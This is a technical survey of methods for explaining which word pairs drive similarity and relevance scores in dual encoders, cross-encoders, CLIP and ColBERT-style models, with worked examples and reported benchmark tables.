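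A network that reproduces the counting rule perfectly isn't quite guaranteed to have the same explanation as the rule, although the test relies on this. The network learned the right answers for digits, but gradients and relevance also depend on its internal weights, which can differ between networks that give the same answers.

They then applied such scores to scanned tables of numbers from astronomy textbooks of the 15th to 17th centuries. A generic image network's similarity score for two tables depended partly on their borders, while a network built to detect pairs of neighbouring digits matched the numbers themselves. One pair of tables was enough to reveal this difference, which is useful in a field where labelled examples are scarce.

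### Adapting BiLRP to transformers

Transformers contain operations for which the original rules don't preserve the total. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, combined BiLRP with rules that other researchers had developed for explaining single-text transformers:

- For attention, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} h_i$, the rule treats the weights $p_{ij}$ as constants, so relevance flows only to the vectors $h_i$.
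- Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its spread. The rule treats the spread as a constant.
- For GELU, a smooth activation function, relevance flows in proportion to the activation.
- All other layers use the basic LRP rule with $\gamma = 0$.

The rules affect only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same.

Because of the attention rule, BiLRP may give little credit to a word that matters mainly because it directs attention to another word. In the worked example, the encoder multiplied $a_1$ by $a_2$, and integrated Jacobians gave each of them 1.5 with $b$. If $a_1$ were an attention weight and $a_2$ the content it multiplies, BiLRP would give the whole 3 to $a_2$ with $b$ and nothing to $a_1$.

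The scores are also not exactly complete. On 300 sentence pairs, the relevance that reached the input rose in proportion to the values in the sentence vector but did not equal them. The gap disappeared when Vasileiou and Eberle set the model's bias terms to zero. With Hessian × Product, the two quantities showed no relation.

Their own test with a known answer used real sentences. They trained BERT to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences share, so that the true matches are the pairs of identical nouns. The average cosine between each method's matrix and these matches was:

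| Method | Agreement with the true matches |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Products of token vectors | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Products of token vectors linked identical words of every kind, including those the model should have ignored. Hessian × Product was more selective but produced many negative scores.

This is the best direct evidence that BiLRP finds the right pairs in a text encoder, but the test is easy in some respects. Identical nouns are simpler to match than "guitar" and "banjo", which are related only by meaning. On new sentences, the model's count was typically off by about 0.9, so it hadn't learned the rule perfectly. An explanation that faithfully reflected these errors would have scored below 1.

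A second test used ordinary similarity models. For each sentence, Vasileiou and Eberle summed each token's pair scores, then started from an empty sentence and added tokens from the highest total to the lowest. After each step, they measured the distance between the partial sentence's vector and the full sentence's vector. The table gives the area under the curve of these distances on 1,379 sentence pairs, where lower is better.

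| Encoder | Random order | Products of token vectors | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| Sentence-BERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT (decoder-only) | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP was significantly better than the alternatives for every encoder, though its lead was small for SGPT. The other two methods were hardly better than a random order, and for BERT they were worse than random. Because the test turns pair scores into single-token scores, it doesn't check whether BiLRP matched the right words with each other.

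When the method was applied to whole datasets, the strongest positive contribution in a BERT model without similarity training came from matching the separator markers at the ends of the two sentences. Every sentence has this marker, so the match carries no information about meaning. This model's rank correlation with human ratings was 47.3, compared with 84.7 for Sentence-BERT, where the separators mattered much less.

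On biomedical texts, BERT and Sentence-BERT relied on word pairs such as "cancer" and "cancers", and they matched words this way even when the two texts were about different findings. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that this strategy works for texts that really are similar but fails when they differ by something like a negation. All three models they tested on these texts predicted high similarities more accurately than low ones, which fits this explanation.

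### Matching captions with images

Moeller and colleagues extended integrated Jacobians to CLIP. The derivation doesn't require the two encoders to be the same, so $g$ can process an image and $h$ a caption. The references are a black image and a row of padding tokens. The extended method gives a score for each pair of an image patch and a caption token. It appeared as XCLIP in the comparison with FIxLIP.

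Some image datasets mark each object with a box, so the matches can be checked. Moeller and colleagues selected the caption's word for an object and found the image patch with the highest score for that word. The table shows how often, in percent, this patch lay inside the object's box for OpenAI's original CLIP on two collections of captioned photos.

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Products of output vectors | 21.4 | 23.3 |
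| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Products of hidden vectors | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.1 |

InteractionLIME is a version of LIME that fits products of text and image features. Interaction-CAM uses gradients at a single point, and Moeller and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method. The gap between Interaction-CAM and their full method suggests that averaging gradients along the line is worth the extra computation.

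Integrated Jacobians also did best when Moeller and colleagues removed image patches in order of their scores. On captions, InteractionLIME did about as well as integrated Jacobians with OpenAI's CLIP model and slightly better with another CLIP model, so the advantage of integrated Jacobians over sampling methods is clearest for images.

CLIP often lowers the similarity for parts that don't match, in addition to raising it for parts that do. When a photo contained two different objects, the word for one object had a positive score with its own box in 97.1% of cases and a negative score with the other object's box in 65.6%. Replacing an object in the caption with a wrong one also lowered the score between the object's word and its box 95.2% of the time in 100 hand-edited captions, and 74.1% of the time in a larger set of automatically generated captions.

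How well the matches agreed with the boxes depended on the model and the object. For a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, the top patch fell in the right box for 63.3% of COCO objects. This rose to 83.2% after further training on whole COCO images and their captions, without boxes. Before that further training, an average of 92% of the positive score for sheep fell inside the box, compared with 7% for snowboards.

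Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 clear failures for each of three models and sorted them into five types. About half came from scenes where objects usually appear together, such as tennis courts, kitchens and bathrooms. In these scenes, the word for one object often had positive scores with the other objects too. In the remaining failures, the scores extended slightly beyond the box, something hid part of the object, the scene was unusual, or the model mistook one object for another.

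A miss can come from the model or from the explanation, and the boxes alone don't show which. The figures rose sharply when only the model changed, so many of the earlier misses probably came from weaknesses in the model.

### Predicting where people look

In August 2026, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó asked in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* whether these scores resemble human eye movements. In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys. When people heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before it was mentioned, but when they heard "the boy will move", they did not favour the cake, because the toys can be moved too.

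Shankar and colleagues used four CLIP models to compute pair scores for the 18 original pictures and their sentences. At each point in a sentence, they added up the scores of the words so far and compared the object of the sentence with the other objects in the picture. They set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

Before the object's name appeared in the sentence, the preference for that object was 0.267 higher after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move". After the name appeared, the difference was 0.033 and no longer significant. All four models showed the early preference. A baseline that used only the text encoder and the objects' names showed a weak, nonsignificant trend in the same direction.

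The result depends on discarding the negative scores. With the raw scores, none of the four models showed the effect. One other way of rescaling the scores produced it in three models, and another produced it in two. Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. This seems to conflict with the finding that negative scores reflect mismatched objects in captions. Both may be true, since a score can have the right sign most of the time but vary too much in size to be summed reliably over a whole picture. Shankar and colleagues also left out a fifth model, whose scores for the target object were already negative at the verb.

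The way they computed the scores may also be a problem. They encoded the whole sentence once, relying on the fact that CLIP's text encoder computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. The vector for "eat" therefore contains no information about "cake". But the pair score for "eat" also depends on gradients of the final sentence vector, which the model computes after processing "cake". Both versions of each sentence end with the same object, so this alone shouldn't create the difference between the verbs. Encoding each partial sentence separately would rule out any influence from later words.

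Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may simply have learned that "eat" and pictures of cake occur together. They point out that the human data from this experiment can't rule out the same explanation. The scores resemble human behaviour, which is evidence that they are plausible, but the study doesn't test whether they are faithful to what CLIP computes.

### Choosing between the two methods

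None of these studies ran integrated Jacobians and BiLRP on the same text encoder, so the choice between them has to be based on what each method requires and on separate tests.

BiLRP is the better starting point for finding which words matched in a BERT-like encoder. It has passed a test with known word pairs in real sentences, and it traces the score back to the input tokens. Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per pair with 768-dimensional sentence vectors, on an older graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. A program can store the backward passes for one text and reuse them when that text appears in another pair. Eberle and colleagues saved time on their image network by randomly projecting its output onto 100 dimensions, and the explanations were still detailed enough.

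Integrated Jacobians are preferable when the architecture is unusual or the two encoders differ. They need only gradients, which standard software calculates for any differentiable model, whereas BiLRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. If a rule is missing, the software uses the ordinary gradient without showing an error, and the scores become less reliable.

Integrated Jacobians are also the right choice when the scores must add up, for example to report that one match accounts for a third of the similarity. The exact version guarantees that they do, if retraining is possible and the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Otherwise, the approximate version at a late layer is usually feasible, with 50 points as a first attempt. It is worth checking two things before relying on the result. The matrix entries should add up to the mixed difference $D$; if they don't, there are too few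 points on the line. $D$ should also be close to the model's score; if it isn't, the reference is unsuitable.

If an important decision depends on one match, it makes sense to check that match with the mixed difference from removing the two words, which doesn't depend on gradients or propagation rules.

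## Pair scores from inside models that read both texts together

Integrated Jacobians don't work for a joint encoder. After its first layer, the vector for "banjo" in one text already includes information from "guitar" in the other. The output therefore doesn't split into products with one factor per text, and the double integral of second derivatives doesn't separate into two single integrals. With 50 points on the line for each text, a dual encoder requires gradients at 100 points, while a joint encoder would require second derivatives at all 2,500 combinations.

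Word removal still works on models that read both texts together. With access to the model's internals, one can also compute pair scores from the attention weights, from gradients with respect to those weights, or from second derivatives along a single line. A more direct test is to block the attention between the texts and run the model again.

### Reading the attention weights

Attention is the only step in which a joint encoder moves information from one token to another, so it is an obvious source of pair scores. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. For each token it updates, a head assigns attention weights that add up to 1. The weight of "guitar" in the update of "banjo" seems usable as a score for that pair, and getting it takes no extra runs of the model.

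One difficulty is the number of weights. The running example has 56 cross-text pairs, so each head has 112 cross-text weights, one for each direction. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 16,128 cross-text weights in total. Turning these into 56 scores means averaging them or choosing a head, and the explanation depends on that choice. Another difficulty is that after the first layer, the vector at "guitar" also contains information from other words.

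A more basic problem is that an attention weight measures how much of a vector enters the mixture, which may have little to do with the output. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BERT model that predicted contradiction for a MultiNLI pair. In one head, the separator markers had large attention weights but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. The links between "don't" in the first text and "I know" in the second contributed most.

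Jain and Wallace made the general case against attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They showed that very different attention weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to see why any one set of weights should count as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights from its parameters, so finding substitute weights for one input doesn't prove that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They proposed stricter tests and concluded that the earlier work hadn't ruled out attention as an explanation.

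Much of this dispute concerned recurrent networks that classified a single text. Attention may be more informative when a model compares two. In *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that attention ranked word pairs more faithfully than most other methods did for three inference models. But their test favours attention because it keeps the top-ranked attention links and cuts the rest, and keeping the largest weights preserves most of each mixture.

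To test the plausibility of attention, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, trained an inference model on e-SNLI and compared its attention with the words people had highlighted in entailment pairs. They also built a simple heuristic that, without using the model, scores each word by its total similarity to the content words of the other sentence, based on ready-made word vectors.

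The heuristic matched the human highlights better than attention did. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the heuristic's top words as the correct answer and scored the human highlights and attention against them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, the human highlights scored 0.63 to 0.65 and attention scored 0.52 to 0.57. Most of the attention went to articles, punctuation and other words that people rarely highlight.

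Their model is a recurrent network of the kind used before BERT. It gives each word one weight, computed against a summary vector of the other sentence, so there are no word-pair scores to judge. The results are a reason not to show users raw attention, but they don't show whether a transformer's cross-text weights look reasonable.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Self-attention attribution, the method of Hao and colleagues, measures how much the output depends on each attention weight. It applies integrated gradients to the weights instead of the input vectors:

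$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A_h$ is the table of attention weights in head $h$, $A$ contains the tables of all heads in the layer, $F$ is the model's output, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. At $\alpha = 0$, tokens receive nothing through attention in the layer, though each keeps its own vector. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, the weights grow to their real values. A weight of 0.5 on a separator scores zero if the output doesn't change with it, while a weight of 0.1 on "guitar" scores 0.3 if the average gradient is 3.

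Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 points, which takes about a second for 128 tokens on a 2017 graphics processor. Adding up the heads gives one table per layer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A^l) = \sum_h \mathrm{Attr}_h(A^l)$$

The entry for "banjo" and "guitar" in this table is a pair score for layer $l$. Adding these scores across layers gives a single score per pair, but the total loses its meaning because the same effect can be counted more than once. If information passes from "guitar" to "banjo" in layer 3 and from "banjo" to the start marker in layer 11, both links get credit for the same effect on the output.

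In the layer tables for MultiNLI, the strongest links were mostly between nearby words in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and spanned longer distances in the top three layers. Hao and colleagues conclude that BERT first encodes each sentence and then matches the two. In one entailment example, information collected at "supplement" in the first sentence and at "extra" in the second before the model linked "supplement" with "add something extra".

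To test the attributions, they removed the two heads with the highest attributions from every layer, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they chose the heads by average attention instead. The test therefore shows that the attributions identify important heads, but not that they identify the right word pairs.

A second test addresses that question more directly. For a pair labeled contradiction, the strongest links were "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida". Inserting these four words into other pairs at the same positions reduced accuracy on neutral pairs from 82% to 35%. Inserting "with" and "math" instead reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.9% to 0.8%. The model clearly responds to these words, but some of the changed predictions may be correct, because a hypothesis that mentions math no longer follows from a premise that doesn't.

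Later results are less favourable. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared raw attention, bivariate Shapley values and a layer-wise form of attention attribution on BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder model. They removed the words in each method's top pairs and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing the words chosen by layer-wise attention attribution usually changed the prediction less often than removing random words. Raw attention and Shapley values did better. A method that picks less influential words than chance is a poor basis for finding important pairs, although the test can't show whether a method paired words correctly, because it breaks the pairs up into single words.

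### Applying integrated gradients twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. Their method, integrated Hessians, is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. It isn't limited to one architecture, so it can explain a joint encoder without using the attention weights.

The integrated-gradients score of "guitar" depends on the whole input, so integrated gradients can in turn divide that score among all the words. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, this gives

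$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\; d\alpha\, d\beta$$

where $x'$ is the reference. Since each token is a vector, the score of a word pair is the sum of $\Gamma_{ij}$ over the numbers in the two vectors.

In the invented case, the model computes $0.3 + 0.6gb$ for "guitar" and "banjo". The second derivative is 0.6 everywhere and $\alpha\beta$ averages one quarter, so the method attributes 0.15 of the score of "guitar" to "banjo", and 0.15 of the score of "banjo" to "guitar". These two entries add up to 0.3, half of the mixed difference of 0.6. The other half is on the diagonal of the table, 0.15 for each word. All four entries add up to 0.6, as completeness requires, but a diagonal entry is not the effect a word has alone, which is zero for both words here.

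Integrated Hessians do distinguish the two models from the four-word example. In Model 1, the entries for $a_1$ with $b_1$ add up to 0.5 and those for $a_1$ with $b_2$ are zero. In Model 2, these values are swapped.

The double integral reduces to a single integral over $t = \alpha\beta$ with the weight $-t\ln t$, because the integrand depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their product. At each point where it evaluates the integrand, the program needs one backward pass for the gradient and another for each word whose pair scores it calculates. With 50 points and all 15 words, this makes 800 passes, compared with 50 for ordinary integrated gradients. The seven words of the banjo sentence are enough to cover every cross-text pair, which halves the number to 400. Memory is often a tighter limit than computing time, because the program has to store the gradient calculation to differentiate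 it again.

The method can also fail without warning. Many networks use the rectifier (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$. Its slope is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is undefined. A model that computes $\max(0, g + b - 1)$ outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. This is a pure interaction, yet the calculated second derivatives are all zero, and so is every pair score.

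The usual remedy is to replace the rectifier with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which slightly changes the model being explained. BERT already uses a smooth function, GELU. Attention multiplies vectors together, so its second derivatives don't vanish. In a transformer with rectifiers, the method would therefore still detect interactions that arise in attention, but it would miss those that arise at the rectifiers' kinks. All the scores should sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a mismatch reveals the problem.

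### Blocking attention

Attention weights and gradients describe a model as it runs, while an intervention changes one part of the model and measures the effect. To test whether a joint encoder relies on matching the two texts, one can block attention between their words in some layers and record how the output changes. Unlike removing words, this leaves both sentences complete and fluent. Extending the block one layer at a time shows in which layers the exchange between the texts matters.

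The result depends on whether the program blocks attention before or after softmax. Suppose the start marker attends to itself and to "guitar" with unscaled strengths of 1 and 3, which softmax divides by their sum to get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Setting the weight of "guitar" to zero after softmax leaves the start marker with 0.25 of its own vector. If "guitar" had been a weaker match, with a strength of 1, the start marker would have kept 0.5, so the result still depends on the blocked word. Blocking the link before softmax removes this dependence, because the start marker's weight on itself is then 1 in both cases.

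Even if "guitar" and "banjo" can't attend to each other, the separator can carry information between them if both can attend to it. A complete block therefore has to cover the special markers too. If blocking a single suspected match changes the output a lot, that is good evidence that the link mattered, but a small change doesn't show that the model made no use of the two words.

### What BERT rerankers do

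Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, applied this kind of test to three trained rerankers, MiniLM (12 layers), MonoBERT-base (12 layers) and MonoBERT-large (24 layers). They tested the models on web search, for which the models were trained, and on unfamiliar subjects such as finance and medicine. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which is higher when a model places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results.

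They first stopped document words from attending to each other in the first layer, then extended the block to higher layers. Ranking quality began to fall when the block reached the middle layers, but it stayed far above chance even when the block covered every layer. They then stopped all attention among the query and document words, both within each text and between the two. This always reduced quality more, and when it covered every layer, all three models ranked no better than chance on web search. On unfamiliar subjects, the two MonoBERT models kept part of their quality, presumably because the start marker still gathered some information from both texts.

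The second test doesn't isolate the matching, since it also prevents each text from forming its own context. A finer method learned which attention links to block while preserving the predictions. It lowered nDCG@10 by at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, and no difference was statistically significant. Combined with gradient scores for the attention heads, the surviving links suggest the following sequence:

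1. From the early to the middle layers, query and document words exchange information with each other and, in the same layers, with the other words of their own text.
2. In later layers, information flows mainly into the query words. In MiniLM this happens in the ninth and tenth layers.
3. In the last few layers, the start marker collects the result. Cutting it off from all other tokens did little harm until the block reached these layers.

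This differs in part from the account of Hao and colleagues, in which BERT encodes the sentences before it matches them. The rerankers start matching before they finish encoding. Both accounts may be right for their own models, since the tasks and measurements differ.

To see what the heads match, Vast and colleagues compared the heads' attention on relevant and random documents. Some heads concentrated on a few document words only when the document was relevant. In the early and middle layers, these heads mostly linked identical words in the two texts. Heads in later layers linked different words with related meanings. In MonoBERT-large, the two most distinctive heads no longer stood out when the irrelevant documents shared many words with the query, so shared vocabulary alone seems to activate them.

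Earlier work by Lu and colleagues gives some independent support for these heads. They traced matching heads in MiniLM by altering its internal calculations, and their list includes eight of the ten heads that the gradient scores ranked highest. This overlap is better evidence for interpreting attention than a few convincing pictures, but it applies to selected heads, not to an average over all heads.

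MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking quality even when its start marker could draw only on itself in every layer, which should have left the marker with no information about the query or the document. Vast and colleagues attribute this result to the leak described above. They had set the weights to zero after softmax, so the remaining weight still reflected how strongly the start marker would have attended to everything else.

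They then set that remaining weight by hand for one query and an unrelated document. Raising it made MiniLM score the document as more relevant. They suggest that MiniLM detects signs of irrelevance and scores a document as relevant if it detects none. One pair is weak evidence, but some of MiniLM's heads also attended more across the texts when the document was irrelevant, which fits the suggestion. If it is right, pair scores for a relevant document could be small even when the match is good, and the informative scores would be the negative ones for irrelevant documents.

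### What a reranker can do without

In *MICE*, a companion study, Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) trained new rerankers with parts of the attention blocked from the start. They blocked the links before softmax, so no information leaked. One series used MiniLM and the other Ettin-32M, a small model with the newer ModernBERT design. The table gives nDCG@10 on web search and on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from other fields. Each row adds a restriction to those above it.

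| Restriction | MiniLM, web | MiniLM, BEIR | Ettin, web | Ettin, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Most links of the special markers blocked | 63.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 47.8 |
| Start marker can't attend to the document | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Document can't attend to the query | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Query can't attend to the document in early layers | 62.6 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 42.8 |

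In the last row, the two texts do not interact in the first 4 of MiniLM's 12 layers or the first 6 of Ettin's 10. This set of restrictions lowers web search scores by little more than a point. In other fields, MiniLM still ranks better than it did without restrictions, while Ettin loses 5.5 points. Vast and colleagues suspect that ModernBERT rerankers work differently and that findings from BERT don't apply to them.

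Attention in one direction is apparently enough. A MiniLM model in which the query never attends to the document also reached 63.0 on web search, though only 44.9 on BEIR.

The trained rerankers match words in their early layers, but a retrained one can do without this early matching because retraining lets it move the matching to later layers. These figures therefore can't explain the predictions of an existing reranker. They show which interactions the task requires, and a model may well use others.

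### Finding the matches that are enough

The same kind of blocking can explain a single prediction. AREC (Jiang and colleagues, 2021) searches for a small set of word pairs that preserves the model's output when all other cross-text attention is blocked. They designed it for co-attention models, which compute a table of similarities between the words of the two sentences and use it to mix each word with its likely counterparts. They applied it to two older networks of this type, DA and ESIM, and to BERT.

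AREC learns a mask $Z$ with one entry per word pair, 1 to keep the pair and 0 to block it, and multiplies the attention weights by it. In BERT, the same mask applies to the cross-text weights of every head in every layer. The search minimises

$$\lambda_0 L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

The term $L_0$ is the distance between the model's original output and its output under the mask, measured before softmax. $L_1$ is the number of pairs kept. $L_2$ counts the two-by-two windows of the mask that contain exactly three ones. These windows occur where the kept pairs form a ragged shape, so the penalty favours rectangles, which match a phrase in one text with a phrase in the other.

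The guitar and banjo sentences have $2^{56}$ possible masks, too many to try, so AREC searches with gradients. To make this possible, it lets the mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds them at the end. It also relaxes the two readability terms whenever too many of its trial masks change the predicted label.

For "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and "People walk through a store", AREC kept the pairs "Passengers" with "People", "car driving" with "walk through", and "street" with "store". The table compares AREC with other methods for BERT on SNLI. The methods that only rank pairs kept enough pairs to come about as close to the original output as AREC did.

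| Method | Output change, top pairs only | Pairs kept | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREC | 0.43 | 6% | 3.98 |
| Attention weights | 0.52 | 28% | 2.19 |
| DiffMask | 0.62 | 14% | 3.08 |
| LIME on word pairs | 0.82 | 40% | 2.42 |
| Integrated gradients on word pairs | 1.45 | 60% | 2.28 |

DiffMask trains a separate network to predict masks. The first column averages over different numbers of kept pairs, and lower is better. For the running example, 6% would be about three pairs. Two annotators rated readability on 300 examples. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AREC optimises most of the automatic measures, so its lead partly reflects the choice of test. On ESIM, plain attention beat AREC on the first measure, 0.24 to 0.40.

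Jiang and colleagues' best evidence comes from using AREC's explanations to repair a model. On pairs such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", AREC showed that all three models matched identical words regardless of who advised whom, and so predicted entailment. Jiang and colleagues then allowed attention only between identical verbs and between phrases with the same role in the sentence. Without retraining, BERT's accuracy on such non-entailed pairs rose from 43% to 96%, which suggests that the matches AREC found probably contributed to the error. The same repair failed on another type of pair from the same test set, where accuracy fell from 4% to almost zero.

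The 2026 findings on rerankers expose a weakness in AREC. AREC multiplies the attention weights after softmax, so the surviving weights still depend on the blocked words, and in BERT the special tokens can carry information past the mask. The pairs it keeps may therefore not be enough on their own to justify the label. They may also not be the only sufficient set, since AREC may keep only one of two matches that each justify the label.

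### Decoder-only models

There is much less evidence on decoder-only language models that receive both texts in a prompt. Sun and colleagues left out large decoder-only models because they lacked the computing power, and both reranker studies from 2026 cover only encoders. The metagame examples on Gemma 3 are an exception, but they don't include a test of whether the pair scores are faithful. Vast and colleagues mention a study of language models fine-tuned for reranking, in which Chowdhury and colleagues could determine from the internal vectors how many of the query's words a document contains. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

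The methods mostly carry over when the weights are public. Since a token can attend only to earlier ones, each head has 56 cross-text weights for the running example instead of 112, all from the second text to the first. Blocking these links is simple, but the block must also cover any instructions that follow the texts and the positions where the model writes its answer, because these can attend to both texts. The MICE results suggest that attention in one direction can be enough for a good comparison, but they come from small encoders trained for the purpose. Repeating the analysis with the two texts swapped would show how much the matches depend on their order.

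Some methods are impractical for large models. Integrated Hessians need far more memory when a model has billions of parameters, and fast attention software usually doesn't store the weights that attention attribution requires. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it may compare "guitar" with "banjo" in that text, and a pair score for the final label would then credit the written reasoning instead of the two original words. None of these methods works on models available only through an online interface, so the remaining option is to remove or replace words.

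## Models whose score is built from word alignments

The methods so far recover matches from a trained model. One can instead design a model that builds a table comparing the words of the two texts and computes its score from a few entries. Those entries serve as the explanation, which takes almost no extra computation.

### Adding up the best matches

The best-known design of this kind is ColBERT's late interaction, which adds up each query token's best match in the document:

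$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ is the vector of query token $i$ and $d_j$ the vector of document token $j$. All vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine. Take the query "cheap computer" and the document "affordable gaming PC", with invented similarities:

| | affordable | gaming | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| computer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

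The best match in the first row is 0.8 and in the second 0.9, so the score is 1.7. The explanation is two pairs, "cheap" with "affordable" and "computer" with "PC". It is exact, because the two values sum to the score and the other four entries contribute nothing. It also needs no reference input.

Each number is a match's share of the score, which can differ from the match's effect on the score. If the vector for "PC" is removed, the best match for "computer" becomes "gaming", at 0.5, so the score falls by 0.4 instead of 0.9. The mixed difference for "computer" and "PC" is also 0.4. A large share also may not explain why one document ranks above another. If a page about an affordable gaming chair scored 0.8 and 0.5 on the two query words, "cheap" would supply nearly half of the first document's score but would not contribute to its lead over the chair page.

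Taking the maximum discards most of the table. Khattab and Zaharia found that replacing the maximum with the average similarity made the rankings worse. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) looked for useful information in the discarded entries of two recent models, but the similarities below the top match looked much the same for relevant and irrelevant documents.

Other tasks may need more matches. Qian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Vector Retrieval as Sparse Alignment*, wrote the score in a more general form:

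$$s(q,d) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}A_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the table of similarities, $A$ determines which entries count, and $Z$ is the sum of the entries of $A$. In ColBERT, $A$ is 1 where $S$ has the largest entry of each row and 0 elsewhere. Qian and colleagues let each query token match several document tokens and used at most eight labeled examples per task to choose how many. This raised nDCG@10 by up to 15.7 points when searching for arguments on a topic. Questions about a single fact usually needed few matches.

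ColBERT also gives every query token the same weight. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a 129-parameter component that weights them individually. The score is still a sum over query tokens, so the explanation remains exact if it includes the weights.

### Limiting the number of matches

In ColBERT, several query tokens can match the same document token, and a long query produces a long list of matches. Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, controlled both with optimal transport, a method for moving goods between two sets of places at the lowest total cost. The places are the words or sentences of the two texts, and the cost $C_{ij}$ of aligning two of them is the distance between their vectors. The alignment $P$ minimises

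$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the amounts that each word must send or receive. They add up to 1 in each text.

The solution is sparse because the objective and the constraints are linear. Such a problem always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed alignments, and a corner has at most as many non-zero entries as there are independent constraints. Texts of $n$ and $m$ words give $n+m-1$ independent constraints, because the two sets of totals have the same sum. The guitar and banjo sentences would therefore have at most 14 aligned pairs out of 56.

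Fourteen pairs are still a lot to read, so Swanson and colleagues added dummy words that any word can align with at zero cost. To get exactly three pairs, the program adds 5 dummies to the 7 words of the banjo sentence and 4 to the 8 words of the guitar sentence. Both sides then have 12 items of equal weight, and each item aligns with one item on the other side. Every pair of real words has a positive cost, so the lowest-cost solution aligns as many real words as possible with dummies. Five guitar words and 4 banjo words align with dummies, and the remaining three on each side pair up with each other. A different number of dummies gives an alignment in which each word has one partner, or at most a fixed number of partners.

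Swanson and colleagues tested the method on finding similar posts in StackExchange technical forums and on finding news articles that cover the same story. Their model aligned sentences. The table shows the percentage of cases in which its top-ranked document was correct and the average number of sentence pairs it aligned.

| Method | Forum posts | Pairs | News articles | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
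| Transport, no extra limit | 86.1 | 8 | 97.2 | 48 |
| Transport, one partner each | 83.9 | 4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Transport, fixed number of pairs | 87.8 | 2 | 96.6 | 6 |
| Attention | 88.0 | 23 | 96.3 | 637 |
| Sparse attention | 88.3 | 19 | 97.1 | 330 |

Using two pairs of sentences was thus almost as accurate as using 23 on the forum posts. The score in these tests is the total cost of the aligned pairs, so the explanation is exact, as it is for ColBERT.

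The explanation is no longer exact when the model has to choose a label. On e-SNLI, the alignment only selects which word vectors enter a small network, which then predicts the label. A reader can see which words the network received, but not how much each pair contributed to the prediction or which label it supported. With three aligned pairs, accuracy was 81.3%. The attention model reached 82.1% with all its weights, but fell to 76.3% when Swanson and colleagues removed the weights close to zero.

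The three-pair model's words matched the human highlights with F1 scores of 28.6 on the premise and 50.0 on the hypothesis. Marking every word would score about as well, so these results are weak evidence that the alignments look reasonable to people.

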